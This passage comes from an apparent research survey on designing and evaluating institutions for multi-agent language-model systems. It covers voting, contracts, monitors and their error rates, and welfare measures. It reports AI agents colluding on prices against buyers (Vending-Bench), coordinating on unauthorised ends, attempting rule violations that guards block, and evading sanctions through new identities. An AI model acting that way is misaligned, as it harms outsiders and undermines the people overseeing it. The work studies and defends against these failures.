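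Rehm then tried three changes in the smallest fishery. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the success rate to 15 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Letting the models reason at length raised it to 27.5 per cent, and so did giving the group 100 units of savings at the start. But these two changes left very different numbers of agents in the group. All 11 successes with longer reasoning involved reducing the number of members, and the games that lasted all 12 rounds ended with an average of about two of the five agents. With savings, the average was about four, and ten games kept all five. The success rate includes no penalty for expelling an agent, so it is a poor measure of the original group's welfare.

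Whether a law passed also depended on how the ballot described it. Rehm edited one law into two versions. One expelled an agent immediately, and the preview named that agent. The other expelled the agent in a later round, and the preview didn't show the expulsion. The immediate version won 8.3 per cent of votes and the delayed version 54.7 per cent. Most voters had noticed what the delayed law would do, since 66.7 per cent mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote. In another test under severe scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 91 per cent of the time when reminded in the prompt of their duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time when told to consider their own interests.

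### Predicting which rules agents will adopt

If agents choose their own rules, a theory has to predict which rules they will adopt as well as what those rules will do. Rehm's ballots suggest that adoption can depend on details that a description of the rule, the situation and the agents would normally leave out, such as whether a preview names the person affected. In a review of voting experiments with people, Dal Bó reports evidence that whether participants vote for an efficient institution may depend on how well they understand the situation.

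Dal Bó and colleagues warn that a rule imposed at random may not have the same effect as it would if agents chose it. Their method of comparing the two should be easier to use with language models than with people. After a vote, an experimenter could copy every agent along with its memory and apply the same rule to both sets. The experimenter would tell one set that its votes had chosen the rule, and the other that the computer had. The two sets would start out identical, so any consistent difference over repeated runs would come from what they had been told about the choice. None of the three language-model studies compares a chosen rule with the same rule imposed on the same agents, so it is unknown whether having voted for a rule makes any difference to language-model agents.

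## Why has no general theory emerged, and could there be one?

The effect of a rule has so far depended on the game, the agents and possibly who chose the rule. Nobody has turned these findings into a theory that predicts how a new mechanism will affect a new group. There are at least five possible reasons. Better experiments could remove some of them, but others may be permanent.

### More than one equilibrium

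Equilibrium selection accounts for some of the failures, including the different ways that models responded to the same rule in Chen's elimination game.

But game theory has also been wrong when it predicted a single outcome. It predicted that the strangers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment would never punish or contribute, but they did both. A better account of equilibrium selection wouldn't have corrected that prediction, since any other equilibrium would have relied on empty threats.

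### Effects that depend on combinations

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argues that social behaviour has high causal density, meaning that many causes affect each outcome and the effect of one often depends on the others. Experimenters therefore can't assume that the features they hold constant are irrelevant. For example, Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat.

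If most effects depend on one another like this, the number of cases grows very quickly. The 14 features in that study, reduced to two values each, give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 versions of the game. Those features already include punishment and reward. Adding a written rule, a reputation system, a mediator and a contract, each either present or absent, raises the total to 262,144. Using seven populations, as in Chen's study, raises it to 1,835,008. Playing each version once would take 54 times as many games as Chen ran.

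A theory is still possible, because the features may interact only in small groups. The table shows how many effects researchers would have to estimate for the original 14 features.

| Most features that act together | Effects to estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 3 | 469 |
| 14 | 16,383 |

If features interact only in pairs, a few hundred well-chosen experiments might be enough. The best forecasting model in the punishment study included only pairwise interactions and still did far better than the human forecasters. This result is encouraging, but the study covers only one mechanism.

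### Institutions that result from cooperation

In *Institutions Matter?* (2004), the political scientist Adam Przeworski pointed out a tension between the common claims that institutions shape what people do and that institutions are products of the conditions people live in. If an institution survives only under certain conditions, it is hard to tell whether the institution or the conditions produced the results. For example, communities that already cooperate may be the ones that manage to set up courts and hire guards.

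This explains well why it is hard to learn from field studies, but it doesn't explain why laboratory results vary. Herrmann and colleagues gave students in every city the same power to punish, whether or not the students would have chosen it, and its effect still varied widely.

The conditions may still matter, because antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak. Groups that most need a new institution may therefore be least able to benefit from it.

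### Agents that change when the rules do

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The models described how people had behaved under past policies, but people take policy into account when they make decisions. A new policy could therefore change the patterns the models relied on. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

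Suppose a platform audits 10 per cent of its agents' actions, with checkability of 0.5 and a fine of 240. The expected penalty is 12, which is just enough to deter an agent that would gain 12 by breaking the rule. The platform's records show no violations, so a designer concludes that the agents are honest and halves the audit rate. The records are accurate, but the agents were complying because of the audits, so every agent starts breaking the rule when the expected penalty falls to 6.

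Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. A designer would have predicted the violations if they had known that agents would break the rule whenever the gain exceeded the expected penalty. Language models make this easier in one respect, because an experimenter can put identical copies of an agent under the old and new rules. But it is less clear that language models have stable preferences to model, since Bin Tareaf found that even the order in which a prompt lists the actions can change how much they cooperate.

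Users can also respond to a rule by switching to different agents. In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, users switched to better-scoring models, which brought the average score under repetition close to the level of full cooperation. A forecast based on the original mix of models would have been far too low, even if it had described each model perfectly.

### Studies that researchers can't compare

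When two studies disagree, Almaatouq and colleagues see three possibilities: their conditions differ in a way that matters, their theories conflict, or at least one result is wrong. Researchers usually can't tell which, because the experiments weren't designed to be compared. The conflicting results on reputation are an example, because the two teams designed their systems very differently.

Studies also define success differently, for example as contributions, earnings, the condition of a forest or the number of agents that survive. Statistical reviews can't fully correct for these differences. Almaatouq and colleagues note that a review of more than 400 studies of nudges (small changes to how people are offered a choice) drew criticism partly because the studies varied so much.

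Common measures would make results easier to combine, but the results would still vary. Alsobay and colleagues used the same recruitment, interface and procedures throughout, but punishment produced large gains in some settings and large losses in others.

### The theory of the second best

Even a designer who knew each mechanism's separate effect could not simply add those effects together. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) shows that when the ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, satisfying all the others is generally no longer the best option.

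Suppose that in the four-player public goods game, sanctions raise the average contribution from 4 to 14 points, and each player spends 2 points on punishment, half of it in revenge. A rule against retaliation would cut that spending to 1 point each.

| | Players can retaliate | A rule prevents retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Sanctions | 20.4 | 24.4 |

The best arrangement has both sanctions and the rule. But if nobody can enforce the rule, the group does better with neither. A study that tested sanctions only where players couldn't retaliate would find a gain of 2 points each, and a designer who relied on it could cause a loss of the same size. Nikiforakis's experiment, in which the chance to retaliate eliminated the benefits of punishment, suggests this is a realistic concern.

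The missing mechanism may also be one that protects outsiders. In the earlier example of two firms selling the same two products, an enforceable contract would let the firms divide the market and together gain about 711. Buyers would lose about 889 in surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay. A platform that offers its agents enforceable contracts could therefore reduce total welfare if it has no effective rule against collusion.

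Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that a designer can't infer how a mechanism will work alone from a test that included other mechanisms, or how it will work alongside others from a test of it alone. It doesn't mean that adding a mechanism usually does harm. A general theory would have to predict the effects of combinations of mechanisms, and researchers disagree about whether that is possible.

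### Is mechanism design already the theory?

One view is that mechanism design already provides the theory and lacks only a realistic model of how agents behave. The best examples are auctions and systems for matching people with schools or jobs. Even Almaatouq and colleagues, who are pessimistic about most social science, accept that theory and experiment have built up useful knowledge there.

A model of behaviour could be quite simple. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, assume that an agent tries to maximise

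own payoff + λ × total payoff of the group,

where λ is zero for a selfish agent. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and raises the total by 1, so an agent should cooperate if λ is above 1. The threshold is the same in the four-player public goods game, where contributing a point costs 0.6 and raises the total by 0.6.

Huang and colleagues estimated λ for five language models from their choices in simple games without contracts. They also estimated how consistently each model chose the option it valued most. GPT-4o had a λ of about 4 or more, while the other four models had values at or near zero. This fits Tewolde and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o was the only model that regularly cooperated without a mechanism.

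But λ may change when the mechanism does. Gemma 4 had an estimated λ of zero, and in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma it scored 0 out of 100 for achieving the best total outcome. The experimenters then let its agents discuss and vote on an agreement, and told them that nobody would enforce it. The score rose to 100. An agent with a λ of zero should have ignored the agreement, because it didn't change the payoffs. Explaining why talking made such a difference is a major task for a model of behaviour.

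### Could researchers map the effects instead?

Almaatouq and colleagues propose integrative experiments as an alternative to testing one theory at a time. Researchers first list all the features that might matter, which define a space of possible experiments. They then run a sample of experiments from across that space and fit a model to predict the results of the rest. They can also use the model to choose the next experiments by finding where new data would be most informative. The resulting theory describes where in the space each effect occurs.

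Promising examples come from outside the study of institutions. Psychologists have long held that people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and that they give too much weight to small probabilities. Peterson and colleagues collected choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and found that the strength of both tendencies varied. A model that let both vary with the gamble predicted choices better than the standard theory. Baribault and colleagues varied 16 features of an experiment on subliminal cues and found an effect only where participants could consciously see the cue.

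According to MIT Sloan, the punishment study by Alsobay and colleagues was the first to demonstrate the full approach empirically. Its forecasts for new games are the best evidence that such a map can be made for an institution.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a conventional research programme covering about 100 points in a design space costs tens of millions of dollars, mostly for researchers' time. They think a single integrative experiment could yield as much for about $2 million. These figures are rough. Using language-model agents should make the data even cheaper.

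Critics raised several objections in commentaries published with the article:

- Higgins and colleagues argued that a large experiment is still uninformative if its measures are poor. They cited a review that found more than 280 measures of depression, which often assess different symptoms.
- Vaynberg and colleagues warned that researchers may use the same word for different concepts. "Reputation" would be a single feature on the map, although it meant quite different things in the studies by Tewolde and Ren.
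- Vandekerckhove argued that researchers need a theory to decide which experiments are comparable in the first place.
- Mandel suggested that some behaviour may depend on so many conditions that no result generalises.
- Musslick and co-authors thought that the approach could commit researchers to known kinds of experiment too early and discourage them from exploring new ones.

In their reply, Almaatouq and colleagues say researchers can revise the list of features as they go. If two experiments have the same coordinates but give different results, an important feature is missing. If experiments with different coordinates always agree, the features that distinguish them may not matter. They also point out that poor measures and vague concepts affect conventional experiments too. If no result helps predict any other, they would rather find that out than assume a general theory exists.

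This answers Mandel well, but Vandekerckhove less well. Someone still has to decide whether a vote, an audit and a contract are separate features or different forms of the same one, and the forecasts depend on that choice. A map may also go out of date quickly, because Chen's results suggest that a new model can reverse the ranking of the rules.

### Is case-by-case diagnosis the most that anyone can do?

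Han more modestly describes the findings as regularities, not "a universal theorem". In Han's experiments, institutions helped under three conditions: the group's problem was missing or unreliable information, which better reasoning couldn't fix; the institution used a valid signal that affected behaviour; and the agent making the decision could use the information in the form it received.

The last condition is easy to overlook. In one test, models answered questions using the same passages, presented either in order or in a format based on links between them. They were about 7 percentage points less accurate with the linked format (95 per cent interval, 1 to 13 points). An institution can therefore find the right evidence and still lose part of the benefit by presenting it badly.

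Like Ostrom's framework, Han's conditions are most useful for ruling out interventions, such as fines for violations that an inspector can't identify. Han also tested a procedure that chose an intervention based on a setting's characteristics. In 16 new settings, it came within 0.022 of the best available choice, though the settings all came from the same simulation.

Diagnosis often works only in hindsight. After almost any failure, an investigator can find a condition that was missing. Conditions such as "the agent can use the information" may also be impossible to check without trying the institution, and then the diagnosis adds little to the trial's result. This problem matters less for AI agents than for fishing communities, because a designer can try a rule on copies of the agents first. But trials on copies can't show how users will respond once the rule is in force.

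### Do agents' dispositions have to be part of the theory?

Huang and colleagues argue that no system of incentives can be enough, because contracts can't distinguish every situation that matters. Suppose two firms' agents write software together. A contract can check whether each agent contributes, but not how hard it works. Once the contract has ruled out contributing nothing, an agent's payoffs are:

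| | Other agent makes high effort | Other agent makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 5 | 2 |
| Low effort | 6 | 3 |

An agent always earns 1 point more from low effort than from high effort, so two selfish agents end up with 3 points each instead of the 5 they could have had. Their combined loss of 4 points is the paper's "cooperation gap". High effort lowers an agent's own score by 1 point but raises the total by 2, so agents with a λ above 1/2 close the gap without any change to the contract.

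In general, the gap for a mechanism *M* is

Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\* − *W*ˢ(*M*)],

where *W*\* is the highest possible total payoff in a given situation, *W*ˢ(*M*) is the highest total in any equilibrium among selfish agents, and E is the average over situations. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is always above zero if, for every mechanism, there are situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium.

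The theorem follows almost directly from this assumption, because if selfish agents can't sustain the best outcome in some situations, they will fall short of it there. The paper acknowledges that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or offer unlimited payments for the right outcome. In the software example, paying agents according to the quality of the finished product might close the gap. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how large the gap is in practice.

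In their experiments on that question, five language models played a prisoner's dilemma in which contracts could cover whether agents cooperated but not how much effort they made. The table shows average scores out of 100 for achieving the best total outcome.

| Instruction to agents | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
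| No instruction about goals | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

With enforced contracts and hidden effort, the selfish agents scored about 60 points less than the prosocial ones, which were told to maximise the group's payoff. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the difference was 16 points and could have been due to chance. This supports the claim that contracts fail when they can't cover something important.

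The experiment is weaker evidence that developers must make agents prosocial. Agents with no instruction about their goals scored 87.3 under enforced contracts, so most of the gap appeared only when the experimenters told agents to be selfish. The prosocial agents' near-perfect scores are also unsurprising, because the experimenters told them to pursue what the experiment measured.

Contracts can also fail because agents write them badly. In a fishing simulation from the same paper, enforced contracts did not raise the total catch, even when the fish stock regrew at a known rate and a good limit was possible. The models set the limit too low, and they renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of the rounds in which the contract was inefficient. A theory would therefore have to account for agents' competence as well as their values.

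Prosocial agents also create problems. Huang and colleagues note that a single selfish agent can exploit the others and cause a collapse, so agents would need a way to verify one another's dispositions. They also cite a proof that altruism can do harm in some congestion games, where each agent's best route depends on the routes others take.

It also matters whose welfare an agent cares about. In the earlier example, a firm that breaks the market-sharing arrangement gains 200 and costs its rival 600, so their combined profit falls by 400. If each firm has a λ above 1/2 but counts only the two firms' welfare, neither will break the arrangement, and buyers will keep paying the higher price.

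### What evidence would decide between these views?

The four views overlap, because a measured disposition such as λ could be part of the behavioural model that mechanism design lacks. But they imply different results for further experiments.

| View | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design lacks only a model of behaviour | A model fitted to agents' choices in one game predicts how they respond to unfamiliar mechanisms | The fitted values change whenever the mechanism does |
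| Researchers can map the effects | Forecasts for untested mechanisms and agents improve as the sample grows | Such forecasts stay no better than guessing the average effect, however large the sample |
| Only diagnosis is possible | Investigators' advance predictions for new cases beat those of any general model | Investigators given the same case recommend different mechanisms, or a general model does as well |
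| Dispositions must be included | Under the same rules, dispositions measured elsewhere predict which groups do well | Better contracts bring selfish agents to the same welfare, or dispositions don't carry over between games |

The existing studies don't test most of these predictions. Alsobay and colleagues forecast results in new settings, but for a mechanism and population that had already been studied. A harder test would be to fit a model to the results for six of Chen's seven populations, then check whether it predicts the safest rule for the seventh using only how those agents play without any of the rules.

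## What should an evaluation of an institution measure?

Forecasts and experiments both need an outcome to score, and the cooperation rate is a poor one because agents can cooperate against people outside the group. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in Vending-Bench, the company's simulated vending business. Törnberg (2026) recounts in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 coordinated on ends nobody had authorised. In the Cournot market experiment, the enforced rules were meant to reduce cooperation between the firms, so scoring them by the cooperation rate would have ranked them last.

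Tewolde argues that evaluations should ask who benefits from cooperation and who bears the costs. That takes several measures:

| Quantity | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Net welfare | The agents' average payoff after all costs, on a scale from universal defection (0) to full cooperation (1) |
| Worst-off agent | The lowest payoff of any agent, with and without the institution |
| Harm to third parties | Outsiders' total payoff without the institution, minus their total payoff with it |
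| Errors of the monitor | The share of compliant agents it flags and the share of violators it misses |
| Resistance to exploitation | What cooperative members lose when exploitative agents join, and what the newcomers earn |
| Stability | Net welfare after the agents have had time to adapt, compared with before |
| Recovery | How far welfare falls after a shock and how long it takes to return; the same for an agent punished by mistake |
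| Running cost | Everything spent on operating the institution, per agent and round |

### The group and its worst-off member

An evaluator can put a payoff from the four-player public goods game on the common scale by subtracting 20, the payoff if everyone defects, and dividing by 12, the gain from full cooperation. On this scale, the earlier group that adopted sanctions fell from 0.2 to 0.03. The audit scheme that failed because of poor checkability left players with 13.9 points, a score of −0.51.

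Tewolde et al. and Alsobay et al. both use scales of this kind. Guzman Piedrahita et al. report payoffs in points, but subtract both what an agent spends on sanctioning others and what it loses when sanctioned.

The scale requires knowing the best possible outcome, which is hard to work out in a realistic market. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports raw utility instead. Ng and Shen simulated a market in which 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. The agents bartered for 200 rounds and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering their own. Ng and Shen compared seven mechanisms with a market where agents could only talk, and ran each version once.

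They also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which adds up the payoff differences between all pairs of agents and divides the sum by the total payoff times the number of agents. It is 0 when all agents have the same payoff. In the earlier example where three players punished D, the payoffs were 8.4, 20.4, 26.4 and 26.4, so the Gini coefficient is 60/(4 × 81.6), or 0.18. If all four players had ended with 8.4, the coefficient would have been 0, so a low Gini coefficient doesn't mean that the worst-off agent is doing well.

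Mediation gave the agents in Ng and Shen's market the highest average utility, 1,556, with a Gini coefficient of 0.221. Automatic fines and suspensions spread utility more equally, with a coefficient of 0.068, but the average was 1,288. These figures aren't enough to tell which institution was better for its poorest agent. No published comparison appears to rank institutions for AI agents by the lowest payoff, although the results that Tewolde and colleagues report for each model come close.

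### Harm to third parties

To measure harm to outsiders, an evaluator has to list them before the test and record their payoffs too. An evaluation of the earlier market-sharing contract that covered only the two firms would record a large improvement, even though buyers lose more than the firms gain.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion as communicating and acting together in a way that makes at least one agent outside the coalition strictly worse off, whether or not the colluding agents act in secret or intend any harm. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to establish what a language model intended. But the definition is very broad. It also covers sellers who share a delivery van and cut their prices, because they take customers from a rival. The paper leaves it to the platform's operator to decide which losses count.

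Another approach is to compare what the group achieved with what it could have achieved. *Colosseum* (2026) does this with regret, the shortfall from the best possible result on the group's official objective. The auditor then calculates what the group would have achieved if the suspected coalition had acted differently. Suppose a group scored 80 out of a possible 100, but would have scored 95 if the two members of the coalition had made other choices. The coalition then accounts for 15 of the 20 points of regret. This method detects harm only to the official objective, so it will miss harm to buyers if the objective doesn't include it.

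Agents can also harm outsiders while trying to be helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents tasks designed to carry this risk, and 43.7 per cent of the favours the agents did for one another on these tasks harmed an absent team. Tewolde describes collusion against third parties under the mechanisms in CoopEval as a subject of ongoing work.

### Errors of the monitor

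A monitor can flag compliant agents or miss violators. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents comply with a rule. The monitor checks every agent, flags 5 per cent of compliant agents and 60 per cent of violators, and fines each flagged agent 10 points.

| | Agents | Fined | Average fine per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 900 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Violate | 100 | 60 | 6 |

About 43 per cent of the fines (45 of 105) fall on agents that followed the rule. Breaking the rule raises an agent's expected fine from 0.5 to 6, so the institution deters only violations worth less than 5.5 to the agent, even though the fine is 10.

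Overall accuracy would hide both problems. This monitor classifies 91.5 per cent of agents correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would still classify 90 per cent correctly. The share of fines that are wrongful can also mislead, because it depends on how many agents comply. If compliance rose to 99 per cent and the monitor stayed the same, about 89 per cent of fines would be wrongful. An evaluator should therefore report the two error rates separately.

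In theory, both errors weaken deterrence equally. If the monitor flagged 10 per cent of compliant agents instead of 5, it could deter violations worth up to 5 instead of 5.5. The same would happen if it caught 55 per cent of violators instead of 60. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, tested this with people in a public goods game where an automatic system fined free-riders. Wrongful fines and missed violations reduced contributions by about the same amount.

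However, wrongful fines also take points from people who contributed. Under Markussen and colleagues' formula, if each player has 20 points, the full fine is 16 points and errors happen a quarter of the time, wrongful fines leave each player 4 points worse off than equally frequent missed violations. Participants were willing to pay more to prevent wrongful fines than to prevent missed violations, and this difference in income fully explained their preference.

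In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2009), participants decided whether to steal from others. Wrongful convictions weakened deterrence more than wrongful acquittals did, largely because people disliked risk. Whether language-model agents respond the same way is an open question, so an evaluator can't assume that halving one error rate will have the same effect as halving the other.

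When agents punish each other, the evaluator also needs to know how they respond to unreliable information. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) describes an experiment in which 192 participants in Bonn played the four-player game with reports of each other's contributions that were accurate 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time. People kept punishing even when half the reports were wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy, groups were about as well off as without punishment, and at 50 per cent they were worse off.

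In these human experiments, the researchers set the error rates. For a real monitor, an evaluator has to measure them with test cases that include violations the monitor might miss, because the institution's records contain only the violations it caught.

### Attempted and completed violations

An evaluation should also count attempted violations separately from completed ones. Suppose agents under one institution attempt 2 violations in 100 tasks and nothing stops them. Under another, they attempt 40 and a guard blocks 95 per cent. Both institutions have 2 completed violations, but the second depends heavily on the guard. If the guard's success rate fell to 80 per cent, completed violations would rise to 8.

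*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured both attempted and completed violations in the first study from the POLIS research programme. Two institutions had no completed violations, but agents attempted many under one and none under the other. An evaluator who saw only the number of completed violations would not know whether to worry more about the guard failing or about new agents being less willing to follow the rule.

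### Hostile entrants and new identities

An institution that works among well-behaved agents may fail when others join to exploit them. The simplest measure of this failure is how much the original members lose. Recording what the newcomers earn also helps, because if cheats earn more than honest agents, other users have a reason to copy them.

Ng and Shen added cheating agents to their market in three groups, after rounds 50, 100 and 150. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents always cheated. The table gives the average utility of the honest agents in the first and last 50 rounds.

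| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | +13 |
| Choice of trading partners | 339 | 336 | −1 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 0 |
| Conversation only | 318 | 283 | −11 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | +6 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 256 | −10 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | −8 |
| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | −15 |

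Mediation did best because agents who both delegated a trade could not cheat each other. Punishment by other agents did worst, and left honest agents much worse off than conversation alone did, even before any cheats arrived. But the cheats may not be the only cause of the changes over time. The honest agents also had 150 rounds to find reliable partners, which may be why utility rose under mediation. A run of the same length without new arrivals would separate the two effects.

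Agents that change identity pose a different threat. Törnberg points out that agents can be copied, replaced or run under new names, which makes reputations less valuable and sanctions harder to enforce. If an agent can abandon its account before paying a 13-point fine, the fine deters it no more than the price of a new account would. If a new account costs 3 points, a player in the four-player game would still gain 9 points by free-riding.

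Reputation scores have the same weakness. In Ng and Shen's market, every agent starts with a perfect score of 1 and loses 10 per cent of its current score each time it cheats. After cheating five times, an agent has a score of 0.59, but a new account would put it back at 1. A designer could give newcomers a low score instead, but then honest newcomers would struggle to find partners.

An evaluator could measure this by letting agents buy new identities at several prices and finding the lowest price at which cooperation survives. Nobody appears to have published such a test for language-model agents. Törnberg suggests holding the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable instead, which would make a new account less useful.

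### Agents that adapt

Stability is harder to measure because agents can adapt in several ways. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to better-scoring models, but not agents learning to exploit a mechanism.

Ng and Shen tested a version of that threat by using earlier failures to improve hostile agents' instructions over six attempts. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' utility under mediation by 13.3 per cent, from 1,556 to 1,350. They conclude that hostile agents can weaken mediation but not defeat it.

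The evidence for that is weaker than it appears. The first version of the instructions raised utility by 14 per cent, and each version ran only once, so a change of 13 per cent may be within the normal variation between runs. Ng and Shen's definition of robustness also requires a comparison with a market without a mechanism under the same attack, but they tested the improved attackers only against mediation. Their other requirement, that honest agents' utility stays above zero, is easy to meet. Even the market with punishment by other agents met it against the simpler cheats, with a total of 685.

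Ordinary members may also change their behaviour once they learn which violations go unnoticed, and that can take time. Markussen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai, Hogarth and Villeval in which people continued to cooperate after audits stopped. Cooperation lasted longer if the audits had been rare and irregular, because people took longer to notice that they had ended. After a short test, an evaluator could therefore credit an institution with cooperation that is about to disappear. The evaluator can check for this by continuing the test until welfare stops changing and reporting its final level.

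### Recovery after a shock or a wrongful sanction

An institution may be valuable because the group recovers well when something goes wrong. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, measured this in a game where players pick apples from shared trees. A program that overharvested was present throughout, and the experimenters removed some of the apples up to three times per game. For each indicator of how the group was doing, such as the number of apples left, they calculated a resilience score. In slightly simplified form it is

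ρ = (*t*₀ + *F* × *t*₁ + *R* × *t*₂) / (*t*₀ + *t*₁ + *t*₂).

Here *t*₀ is the time before the shock, *t*₁ the time from the shock to the worst point, and *t*₂ the time from then to the end. *F* and *R* are the average levels of the indicator during the decline and the recovery, as a fraction of its level without a shock. (The printed formula has integrals in place of these averages, but then an undisturbed group would not score 1, as the paper intends.)

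Suppose a shock hits after 40 rounds and welfare reaches its lowest point 10 rounds later. Welfare averages 60 per cent of normal during the decline and 90 per cent over the remaining 50 rounds. The score is (40 + 6 + 45)/100, or 0.91. If the same shock had come after 140 rounds, the score would have been 0.955, because the formula counts each round before the shock as 1. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same schedule.

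Groups of people were more resilient than groups of agents running on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Communication helped the GPT-4 agents more than it helped the people. Testing one size of shock is not enough to judge either kind of group, because larger shocks do not always have worse effects. In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024), which introduced the measure, groups of trained agents were less resilient when two shocks each removed about 30 per cent of the apples than when each removed about 50 per cent.

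Ng and Shen report a simpler measure, the time until honest agents' utility returned to roughly its earlier level. Recovery took 10 to 20 rounds under mediation after each group of cheats arrived. Ng and Shen found no such recovery under punishment by other agents or under the complaints system.

Individual agents also need a way to recover from the institution's mistakes. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, argues that sanctions should be proportional and reversible, and that evaluations should vary how agents can repair the damage after a conflict. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, includes two such protections. Malfunctioning agents go into quarantine, which limits their influence without counting as an offence. If the system later finds that it punished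 an agent for a malfunction, it can correct the record.

*Deliberative Curation* argues informally that these rules limit wrongful sanctions, but does not measure how often such sanctions happen or how quickly agents recover from them. An evaluator could measure recovery by deliberately sanctioning a compliant agent and comparing it with an identical copy that is not sanctioned. The evaluator would record how many rounds pass before the two agents' payoffs match again, along with any loss the sanctioned agent never recovers.

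An agent that attempted a violation should also be able to return to useful work. Abdullah X counts a safe recovery when an agent completes the task within the rules after its attempt is blocked. Under one of the guards, this happened in 44 of 51 cases. A guard that ended every such task could have an equally low violation count but be much less useful.

### Running cost

An institution also uses resources, such as inspectors' time and computing power. An evaluator should count these in net welfare and also report them separately, because the platform may supply them while the agents receive the benefit. In the four-player game, an institution that raises the average payoff by 2 points is worth having only if running it uses less than 8 of the group's points per round.

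An institution can also slow transactions or prevent them. In Ng and Shen's market, agents completed 12,563 trades with conversation alone and 2,717 with contracts. Each contract needed a proposal, a review and two signatures, and many agents rejected contracts or let them expire. Welfare can still rise when agents trade less. Under mediation, agents made 8,330 trades but were better off than with conversation alone, because nobody could cheat them in a mediated trade.

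Ng and Shen count the fees and penalties that agents pay, but not the cost of the computing needed to run each mechanism. This cost is usually easy to record. For example, Abdullah X reports that the 5,280 runs in the POLIS study cost a total of $3.02 in model charges. Dividing such a bill between the institutions would show what each costs to run, but no study appears to have subtracted this cost from the agents' welfare. That would require an exchange rate between dollars and points, which is straightforward to set if agents trade for money but arbitrary in most games.

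### Combining the measures

Combining everything into a single score can hide large differences between the institutions a designer has to choose from. One common index multiplies the average payoff by one minus the Gini coefficient. In Ng and Shen's market, this gives 1,212 for mediation and 1,200 for automatic fines, although the market was considerably richer under one and considerably more equal under the other.

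The choice of weights can also decide the result. Abdullah X calculated a secondary index that starts with the value of the completed task and subtracts small amounts for inconveniences such as blocked actions, but nothing for violations. Here are three of the six institutions in the study:

| | Runs with a completed violation (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12.0 | 7.51 |
| Brief written rule | 7.0 | 7.37 |
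| Enforced rule | 0 | 6.78 |

Having no rule ranks first. On the same data, the brief written rule would rank first if an evaluator subtracted 5 points per violation, and the enforced rule would rank first at 10 points. Abdullah X gives more prominence to the share of tasks completed without a violation, which doesn't depend on these weights.

Other formulas make it harder for a good result on one measure to hide a bad one. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine their four resilience scores with a harmonic mean, which gives more influence to low scores. If three scores are 0.9 and one is 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.6. But this still treats all four scores as equally important, and one of them measures equality. Equality fell slightly when players could communicate, probably because they kept the overharvesting program away from the apples, so their success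 in protecting the apples counted against them.

An alternative is to set minimum standards first, for instance that outsiders lose nothing and that no more than 1 per cent of compliant agents are fined, and then choose the institution with the highest net welfare among those that pass. A large gain for the agents then can't make up for serious harm to somebody else. Setting the standards still requires value judgements, but this method makes them easier to see and dispute. Törnberg similarly recommends scoring what a group of agents can accomplish separately from whether it keeps to its authorised purposes.

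Experiments can't determine which weights or standards are right. Törnberg argues that people must have the final authority over the group's purposes and acceptable risks, and that these people should answer to those affected. A platform's operator is an obvious candidate for this role but may have a conflict of interest, because an operator who takes a percentage of each sale profits when sellers agree to raise prices.

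The people affected can at least show what matters to them. Markussen and colleagues asked participants to pay to prevent one kind of error or the other, which put a price on each. This method works when everyone who bears the losses takes part. If two firms that divide a market set the weights for their own institution, they can give the buyers' loss a weight of zero.

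## How should an institution be tested, and the result reported?

Once evaluators have chosen their measures, they have to show that the institution caused the results. A platform's records from before and after a new rule aren't enough, because users may have changed their agents in the meantime. An experiment can rule this out by changing only the rule.

### The basic design

1. Fix the agents, including the exact model versions, instructions, memory and sampling settings.
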